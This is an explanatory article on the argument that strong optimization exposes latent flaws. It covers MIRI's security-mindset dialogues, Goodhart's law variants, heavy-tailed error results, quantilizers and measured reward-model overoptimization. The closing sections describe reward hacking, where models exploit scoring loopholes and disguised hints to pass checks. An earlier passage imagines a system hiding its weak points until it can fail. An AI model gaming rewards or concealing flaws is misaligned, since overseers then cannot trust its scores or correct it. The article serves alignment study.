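# The argument that strong optimization exposes hidden flaws in decision procedures

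## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about faults that do no harm while a system is weak. A method of reasoning or choosing may fail only in rare cases, which a weak system seldom encounters but a system that searches hard through its options may encounter often. The best-known advocates of this view have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI pursue useful goals. They took much of their outlook from computer security.

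Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives an example from email. Some companies that send automatic messages, such as airline delay notices, did not want replies, so they used an invented sender address at a domain called "donotreply". They assumed that any mail to that address would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received all of it, including "bounces", the messages that come back when a mail server cannot deliver something. Some bounces contained the original text, including bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, quotes the post in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. The companies' software had contained a latent flaw all along, meaning a fault that gives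 wrong results only in cases the system has not yet encountered.

### The argument in five steps

The argument carries this pattern over to artificial agents, and it needs two terms. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects options that score high, for instance the number of options it compares before taking the best. A decision procedure is the method by which an agent forms expectations about its options and picks one, as distinct from the goal it pursues. The steps are then:

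1. An agent's decision procedure has a latent flaw.
2. While the agent is weak and its surroundings are ordinary, it seldom reaches the cases in which the flaw shows.
3. An agent that searches hard does reach them.
4. What holds for flawed scores also holds for flawed reasoning, including an agent's reasoning about itself.
5. So a flaw that is harmless now can become decisive later.

The chain combines steps from different sources. Yudkowsky's dialogues contain something like the first three steps, applied to ordinary software. The closest thing to step 4 is in MIRI's research agenda, which *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three years earlier.

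The dispute is mainly about step 4. The best evidence that search brings out hidden faults concerns reward proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what the designers want. An agent that looks for the highest score will favour options that the score overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. It is much less obvious whether search favours mistakes of reasoning in the same way. Some of these mistakes make an option look better than it is, but others, such as an inability to tell whether one's own logic is sound, do not overrate any particular option.

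A simple model of an agent helps distinguish the two sorts of fault. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave one in a talk at Google, using the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017), the broom's program has a scoring function U and a set A of available actions. For an action a in A, the program estimates E[U | a], the expected score if the broom takes that action. It then searches A for a while and returns an action for which E[U | a] is relatively high. Soares calls this last step "sorta-argmax", after the mathematical name for the option with the maximum value, because no realistic agent has time to evaluate every action.

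In this model, U is the goal and the decision procedure is everything else: what counts as an available action, how the program works out what would follow from each one, and how it searches. The broom's trouble in the film starts with U, which leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. It gets worse because the broom maximizes an expectation. If it gives a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full and has resources to spare, it will keep fetching water to raise that probability, for example in case of a leak. Soares writes that "even small errors in the system's objective function will blow up". He also places what he considers the most neglected and important safety problems inside the sorta-argmax, but he illustrates them with natural selection, which optimized brains for genetic fitness and produced people who care about love, justice and good food. This is another example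 of an agent ending up with the wrong goal, not of an agent with the right goal reasoning badly about how to reach it.

The argument also requires the second sort of story, which might come from agents that must reason about themselves. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world must include the agent itself. A chess program, by contrast, is outside the board, and no piece on the board can read or copy its code. Embedding leads to self-reference, which is reasoning that is partly about the reasoner, such as an agent's proof about what its own program will output.

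### Four kinds of search

"Search" covers at least four activities here, and discussions of the argument tend to run them together.

The broom searches over actions. It compares things it could do and keeps the one with the best expected score.

An agent may also search over proofs, or more loosely over lines of thought. Soares and Fallenstein mention programs that can read each other's source code and play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each program acts on what it can prove about its opponent. More computing time lets a program prove more theorems rather than consider more actions, and in a puzzle called the five-and-ten problem, such a theorem can lead an agent to take the smaller of two sums of money.

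An agent searches over successor designs when it rewrites its own program or builds the system that will replace it. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the agent cannot just check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because if it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter. The agent has to approve the design on general grounds, so its search keeps designs that pass its own test, even if they have flaws the test misses.

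Finally there are outsiders who look for weaknesses, such as hackers going through a server's possible inputs.

The argument depends on what each search rewards. Hackers look for inputs that make a system fail. A search over actions keeps whatever scores high, so it finds failures only where they raise the estimated score. A search for proofs keeps whatever follows from the axioms, and a valid proof is not an error, although an agent may make a bad decision based on it. Experience with hackers is therefore weak evidence about proof search unless someone shows how the two are connected.

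The blog post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that an AI system could attack itself, because making a machine learning system more powerful also strengthens the optimization running through it, including any part that works against the designers. The post compares this to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can collapse all at once. The argument assumes that the system contains a process with its own aims, and critics such as Rohin Shah reply that designers can try not to build one. The post also claims more broadly that a system that works well today may fail once it becomes more intelligent, even if it contains no such process.

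### From computer security to agent foundations

The security expert Bruce Schneier described the attitude behind this argument in a magazine column, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008). He wrote that ordinary engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail". His first example is a toy ant farm that came with a card to send in for the ants. A friend was surprised that one could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down. In another example, a car owner collects her car from the dealership after giving only her last name. Most people would enjoy the convenience, but a few would wonder whether they could collect somebody else's car. The column is about people's habit of noticing such weaknesses and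 does not discuss AI.

Yudkowsky adopted Schneier's term and shifted the emphasis from the attacker to the search. In his dialogue, he imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2400 different inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them trigger behaviour the designer never intended. If inputs arrive at random, the chance that any one of them is bad is about 1 in 10^2300. At a billion inputs per second, the expected wait for a bad one is around 10^2291 seconds, so the fault will never show. Somebody who understands the program may still find a bad input. Yudkowsky's security expert, a character named Coral, concludes, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, later named this idea "Optimization Amplifies".

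Even a random search a trillion times faster would find nothing. The attacker succeeds by using knowledge of the program to steer the search towards inputs that break it, and the number of inputs contributes very little. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a strong search is enough for step 3, because the search's criterion must also have something to do with where the flaw lies. Some advocates admit that this link is loose. In one post on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic asks, "Where does adversarial pressure come from?" The author calls the question legitimate and grants that the slogan "optimization pressure causes weird things" is intuitive to some people but not as crisp as it should be.

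Yudkowsky also divided the security mindset into two skills. The first, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will read the password file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little security, because an attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, including the other five. The second, deeper skill is attacking one's own assumptions. In this example, the assumption is that nobody can read the file. A designer can avoid relying on it by storing a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password but not recover it. The LessWrong entry *security mindset* describes the aim as a positive argument for security that rests on as few assumptions as possible, each of them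 very certain. It adds that building such an argument takes a different mindset from finding holes.

This changes why an edge case, a rare or extreme case in which a normally sound rule may fail, deserves attention. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral explains that they don't have to think an attack through that bug is likely, because the crash has shown that their beliefs about the code are false, and they no longer know what else it might do. On this reading, a hidden flaw matters as evidence about the designers' understanding, even if no search reaches it. The five-step argument makes a different and stronger claim, that a search will reach the flaw, and this may be false even if the first claim is true.

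MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a second dialogue published a day later, describes how such flaws survive. In it, a company is building drones that buy and sell goods, and its head plans to think about security once the prototype works. Coral replies that ordinary testing removes the bugs that trouble many users but leaves "holes that only show up under adverse optimization pressure". She accepts this as a sensible trade-off for software that is offline, handles no money and cannot hurt anyone, which does not describe the drones' software.

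Both dialogues are mostly about software, but Yudkowsky interrupts the first to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general reasoning ability at or above the human level. Someone had told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight. He answered that a designer should not have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the result. He argued more generally that nobody should run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty", even when confident that it will come up empty.

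Yudkowsky's Omni Test applies this argument to the extreme case of an AI that suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If its program would then do harm, its designers should treat that as a bug today, however remote such powers are. He compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if the planets lined up. The engineers should fix the code rather than estimate the odds of the alignment. Designers who use the test don't have to estimate when an AI will become capable enough for a flaw to cause harm. But taken literally, it tests only the AI's goals. An agent that knows every fact has no need to predict the effects of its actions, search for proofs or decide whether to trust a successor, so an AI could pass the Omni Test and still have a bad method for doing all three with limited knowledge.

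MIRI's agenda was about those methods. Soares and Fallenstein begin with an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. This would not have happened on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that tests are not enough for a very capable system, and that its designers also need a formal account of why it should behave well in situations they never imagined. The oscillator supports step 3, but it belongs with the flawed scores because it is a case of a search exploiting a loose specification.

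In their section on decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein discuss a problem with choosing the best action by working out what would happen if the agent took each one. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so evaluating any other requires a counterfactual, a claim about something the program is not going to do. They illustrate the problem with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed, so defection looks better whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Both copies therefore defect and get 1. But the copies must make the same move, so neither could have got 5 or 0, and each would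 have got 3 if they had cooperated.

According to MIRI's agenda, reasoning of this flawed sort seems powerful enough to support smarter-than-human systems, which "could systematically act in undesirable ways" even if otherwise aligned with human interests. This is the closest the agenda comes to step 4, but it falls short. The passage gives a reason to think that a bad decision procedure can survive in a very capable agent, but no reason to think that more search makes the fault worse. The agent in the example ends up with 1 instead of 3 whether it is weak or strong.

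The agenda's discussion of self-reference suggests a different way for a fault to grow. An agent that reasons by formal logic would like to conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons as it does and its own reasoning is sound. Results going back to Gödel show that a formal system that accepts this inference is inconsistent. This matters to Soares and Fallenstein because, if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how well the original agent reasoned about those modifications. One mistake in that reasoning could have enormous effects even if no search had selected for it, since every later version might inherit the result.

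## How search makes rare cases common

The third step of the argument is that an agent that searches hard encounters cases that a weak one rarely does. This step rests partly on arithmetic, which Garrabrant explains in the 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies* using two examples that involve neither an adversary nor an AI system.

Garrabrant begins with random numbers from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. Garrabrant gives about 0.006%, but that figure also includes draws below -4. The largest of 10,000 draws exceeds 4 about 27% of the time, and the largest of 100,000 about 96% of the time. With a million draws, the chance that all of them stay below 4 is around 2 in 100 trillion.

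His other example uses numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the search keeps the one farthest from .499. This slightly favours high numbers, because 1 is .501 away and 0 is only .499 away. Any draw above .998 is farther away than any low number can be. If no draw lands there, the winner is equally likely to come from either end. The chance that the winner is a high number is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.998^N for N draws, which is 51% for ten draws, 93% for a thousand and almost 100% for a million. Replacing .499 with .501 gives low numbers these same chances instead. A test of both versions with ten draws would show almost no difference between them, even though they would give opposite results almost every time with a million.

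### Meeting a flaw and choosing one

In both examples, the search targets extreme numbers and finds them. A latent flaw may be unrelated to a search's target, so we need to distinguish two effects.

One effect of trying more cases is that a rare flaw becomes more likely to appear. If a fraction p of cases triggers a flaw, the probability that N independent cases include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a flaw that affects 1 case in 10,000, this is about 1% after a hundred cases, 63% after 10,000 and almost 100% after a million. The formula suits a program with a million users because the program actually runs on every input they give it.

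By contrast, an agent that compares a million options and takes the best acts on only one of them, so the flawed options it passes over do no harm. How often it takes a flawed option depends on whether the flaw raises the score. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Scores follow the same bell curve as before, and 1 option in 10,000 has a flaw. In one version the flaw has no effect on the score, and in the other it adds 3 standard deviations.

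| Options compared | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Chance that the chosen one has it, if the flaw doesn't affect the score | Chance that the chosen one has it, if the flaw adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.01% | 91% |

If the flaw doesn't affect the score, the best option is no more likely to have it than any other, however many options are searched. If the flaw adds 3 to the score, a high score becomes evidence of the flaw. An option that scores 2 has the flaw only about once in 2,200 cases, but the odds are even at a score of about 4.6 and nearly four to one in favor of the flaw at 5. The best of a million options usually scores above 5.

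A flaw can also make an option look worse than it is. A stronger search then avoids the affected options. The agent loses out if those options were the good ones, but this is not the kind of failure the argument describes.

Powerful agents may also act more often, which gives rare errors more chances to occur. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions with a 0.01% chance of error in each has a 63% chance of making at least one error, even if it compares few options each time. A weak agent that made as many decisions in similar circumstances would face the same odds. Frequent action is therefore a reason to worry about rare cases, but it doesn't support the claim that optimization pressure exposes them.

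### Whether proof is the remedy

Garrabrant's post opens with a puzzle about numbers that contain only the digits 0 and 1 when written in several bases. The number 82,000 has this property in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has found a number above 1 that has it in bases 2 through 6, although people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits long. A mathematician would call the question open, while a scientist would estimate how unlikely such a coincidence is and conclude that no such number exists. Garrabrant would bet with the scientist.

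He roughly describes scientists as good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians as good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The second skill seldom matters in practice, but he thinks it matters in AI alignment because a strong search can turn the remaining 0.01% into the usual outcome. He concludes that the field needs some of the mathematician's precision as well as experiments.

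One later reviewer of the post liked the general point but thought the puzzle undermined it, because the number either exists or doesn't, and building a superintelligence won't change that. Alignment may have questions of the same kind, where a good estimate is enough.

Other readers doubted that mathematical proof was the right model. One pointed out that in practice nobody can prove the security of anything useful except the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, and that the rest of security depends on physics and economics. He added that proofs are fragile, because an almost correct proof is of little use. A defender of the post replied that Garrabrant was asking for an understanding of how such systems work at all, like knowing orbital mechanics before building a rocket, rather than verification of every part. Garrabrant's notes support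 this reading. He calls certainty that an AI system will be safe "an impossibly high standard" and asks for a deep formal understanding like that of steam engines or rockets.

The critic was not satisfied, because rocket engineers understand rockets as physicists do and so know they can ignore gravitational waves. A mathematician's claim about all functions has to hold for the strange ones too.

Another commenter asked when strange exceptions matter, which seems the most useful contribution to the exchange. Optimization makes an exception matter if the exception is the best-scoring solution, or if ignoring it makes a procedure exploitable. Whether either condition holds depends on the details of the problem, as the table above shows. Garrabrant's claim that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically" is too broad, because searching over options does not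 change the frequency of a flaw that does not affect the score.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Where errors do affect the score, choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision makers who choose among several alternatives this way. In their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three unbiased estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

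The gap between the best-looking alternative's estimated and true value grows as more alternatives are searched. If all of them are worthless, the best of a hundred looks worth about 2.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. The chosen alternative is no worse than the others, so the decision maker loses nothing by choosing it unless the wrong expectation leads to further mistakes, such as paying 4.9 for it. Smith and Winkler later corrected some of the simulated figures in their paper but kept the qualitative result that disappointment is smaller when the alternatives' true values are further apart.

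Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how good such alternatives usually are. For example, if true values and errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the decision maker should expect a true value of 2 from an estimate of 4. This removes the predictable disappointment. It can also improve the choice if some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisy ones are pulled further toward the prior's average.

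The optimizer's curse is the mildest of four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish. A basketball coach who picks players by height can run into all of them:

- **Regressional.** Height goes with ability only loosely, so the tallest candidates are good on average but seldom the best, and a coach who expects the general trend to hold for them will be disappointed.
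- **Causal.** The coach gives the players thick-soled shoes. They are taller and play no better, because the shoes don't act on whatever connects height with ability.
- **Extremal.** Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A trend among people of ordinary height says little about someone so far outside the range.
- **Adversarial.** Candidates learn what the coach is looking for and exaggerate their height.

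Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, claim that these forms tend to appear in a set order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, dealing with the forms visible today doesn't guarantee protection against the others. Their reasons are strongest for the last two. Extremal failures may stay hidden under weak optimization because the agent picks only options in the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Adversaries have a motive to wait until testing is over, and a system's own search won't produce adversaries until it is powerful enough.

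The place of the causal form in this order is harder to defend. In Demski and Garrabrant's own example, a person carries an umbrella to make it rain, which fails the first time, with almost no optimization. They present the order as rough and do not derive it. Experiments have provided little evidence so far. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the causal form would have looked just like the regressional one, and the models were too weak to produce the adversarial one.

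Demski and Garrabrant also see a limit to the Bayesian remedy, which corrects for error only if the prior describes the world well enough. A search for the option with the best corrected score can favor options that the prior misjudges, and they doubt that any prior can be trusted to foresee problems with proposals "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior". They argue that this would remain true even if the system's judgments about value perfectly matched a human's. The flaw would then be in the agent's expectations, which are part of its decision procedure, and the search would find the flaw because it makes some option look good.

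### What the tails decide

The harm from selecting on a flawed score depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where G is an option's true value, M is its measured score, and ξ is the error. They keep only the options in the top fraction α by measured score and ask what happens to G as α shrinks towards zero. In most of their cases, the error is independent of the true value.

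The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1 and that the search accepts only options whose measured score exceeds some threshold. An option worth 1 needs a smaller upward error to pass than an option worth 0, so it is more likely to be accepted. The next table, again an illustration, shows how many times more likely it is.

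| Distribution of the error | Threshold 1.1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 30 | 720 | 32,000 |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law (chance of an error above x falls as 1/x^2.5) | 400 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold keeps improving the odds in favour of the good option, because very large errors are so rare that an option with a huge score almost certainly has real merit. With exponential errors, the odds stay the same however high the threshold goes, so after a certain point further search doesn't help. With power-law errors, the good option's advantage disappears as the threshold rises, because an option needs an enormous error to clear a very high threshold whether it is worth 0 or 1. The search then chooses almost at random with respect to true value.

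El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results that follow this pattern. If the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected true value rises and then levels off, which they call weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law, the expected true value rises, peaks and falls back towards the average of options picked without optimization. Score and true value are then negatively correlated among the top candidates, which they call strong Goodhart.

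When both true value and error are normal, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates falls to zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. It stays clearly positive as long as α, the fraction selected, is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. For ε = 0.2, that threshold is about 4 in a million. Even beyond that point, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, so optimization can still be useful when the correlation is near zero.

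If true value and error both follow power laws, the score is an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options when true value has the heavier tail, and a harmful one when the error has a much heavier tail. In one case of the second kind, the harm appeared only when selection was stricter than about one in four million. A designer who had tested the procedure by taking the best of a thousand options, or even a million, would have seen only improvement. This is very close to what the five-step argument predicts for an error in the score.

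El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on how narrowly one can safely select when errors follow a power law. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

In the results so far, selection does no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it can do worse if the error depends on the true value, G. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but has a heavier tail where G is lower. The largest scores then come mostly from very bad options, and as selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

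El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown. The measure used to select an algorithm correctly represents the user's underlying taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the best measured score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about practice, but in the simulation a wrong belief about consequences did as much damage as a wrong goal could have done, since the measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction and differ only in a prediction about how the user will react.

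In a more practical setting, developers often train language models to score highly on a learned model of human preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error in the reward has a light tail, loosening this penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the original model. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed. A related post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, advises "full speed ahead" for light tails and restraint for heavy ones. According to the discussion under the post, "catastrophic" was meant to evoke catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill entirely, and the outcome under the post's assumptions is not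 much worse than random.

Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they mostly assume independent errors, which is a strong assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their case for a limit is stronger than their case that strong Goodhart is a plausible default. Not knowing the tails is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy, and Kwa and colleagues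 found evidence against heavy tails in the reward models they tested.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar objection to the popular version of the argument, in which extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. As he reconstructs it, a strong search covers a much larger space than the one in which the wrong goal and the right one were correlated. The correlation breaks down in the larger space, so one should expect the winning option to be about as good as a random point. Carlsmith says that this is not an airtight argument that the goal has to be exactly right, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The tail results provide part of that explanation by showing that the random-point conclusion is correct for a bounded goal with an independent power-law error, but false if the error is normal.

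Carlsmith also notes that the argument, as usually stated, sets no lower limit on how different the two goals must be, so it would apply to two people with slightly different values, or to one person before and after reading a book that changed her a little. He thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways, and this result is a good reason to do so.

### Choosing less hard

If the trouble comes from taking the option that looks best, an agent could settle for one that looks less good. In 2015 MIRI announced a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor on such agents, which she calls quantilizers. She starts with an agent that maximizes a goal its operators left incomplete, such as a trading program that ignores whether it crashes the stock market.

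A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution P over actions, such as the actions that competent people take in similar situations. The designer must be confident that the average overestimate under P is at most some number c, but doesn't need to know which actions are overrated. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction f, weighted by P, and picks one of these at random in proportion to P.

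Suppose an agent picks at random from the top fraction f of its options, and the expected overestimate across all the options is c. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the expected overestimate for the agent's pick is then at most c/f. In the worst case, all of the overestimation sits in the top fraction, which concentrates it by a factor of 1/f. If c is 0.01, picking from the top 1% gives a bound of 1, and picking from the top 0.1% raises it to 10. A designer who can accept an expected overestimate of up to r sets f to c/r, so with the same c, a limit of 0.5 allows the top 2%.

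In the earlier illustration, where 1 option in 10,000 has a flaw, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses a flawed option at most 1% of the time, however much the flaw changes the score. If the flaw adds 3 standard deviations to the score, the figure is about 0.75%, against 91% for an agent that takes the best of a million options. Searching a million options doesn't raise the quantilizer's figure, because the selection pressure depends on f, not on the number of options. But the quantilizer gives up quality, since the average score in the top 1% is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million ordinary options scores about 4.9.

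The guarantee covers even flaws that nobody has identified, but it is useful only if c is small. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is a disaster that the proxy overrates by a million. The average overestimate, c, is then 100, and a quantilizer using the top 1% has a bound of 10,000, which may be far too high. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They also worry that designers may be tempted to keep raising r, since performance seems to improve each time until the system fails, possibly without warning. And a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

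## What has been measured when systems optimize flawed rewards

Measuring how far a score drifts from the truth requires knowing the truth, and human judgments of thousands of responses are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large model in place of human judges.

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response. In one experiment, researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold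 score, which was not used in the optimization.

The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model itself so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses.

### How the gold score rises and falls

The researchers measured optimization by how far the model's responses had moved from those of the original model. They defined this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n.

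If R is the gain in gold score over the original model, the formulas that fitted the results were:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

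The next table shows the shape of the curve for best-of-n, with invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses compared | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so somebody who saw only that score would notice nothing wrong.

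Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with different forms of Goodhart's law. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score even at the start, and they attribute this shortfall to noise in the proxy, the regressional form. Independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and therefore most of β, to the extremal form. In this form, optimization produces responses unlike any the proxy was trained on, and the proxy scores them less accurately.

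The experimenters chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is some evidence against the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the experimenters could fit a curve only because they had gold scores, and developers who train on human preferences have no such complete record of the truth.

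The distance d is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning covers much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same d reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike.

### Better evaluators

A larger proxy weakens the effect. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, but β shrank as they grew, so the gold score peaked higher and later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced the decline.

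In a comparison of only two sizes of language model, the larger model did not exploit the proxy any faster. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both reached their peak at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modelled theoretically how much improving the evaluator can help. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence the designer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Optimizing beyond K ≈ log M brings no further benefit and risks a decline. They tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of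 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, but for the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

So more data makes stronger optimization safe, but the amount needed grows very quickly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the best achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

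### Reward hacking during training

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A model can pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how reward hacking spreads during training. They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems whose scoring contained known loopholes, and recorded 325 training runs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The training recipe mattered, and presenting easy problems before hard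 ones made hacking worse.

The onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, which is consistent with larger batches being more likely to include a rare success. If 1 attempt in 100 finds a loophole, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. Training then makes the successful behaviour more common, because each success changes the model that makes the later attempts. This process therefore needs to find the loophole only a few times, unlike an agent that picks one option and discards the rest.

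Making a flaw harder to exploit can delay hacking without preventing it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems could get the answer from a hint. The researchers disguised the hint with up to three steps of calculation, for example by writing 3×3+3 in place of 12. The model needed more training to exploit the disguised hints, but its reward came close to the maximum in every version.

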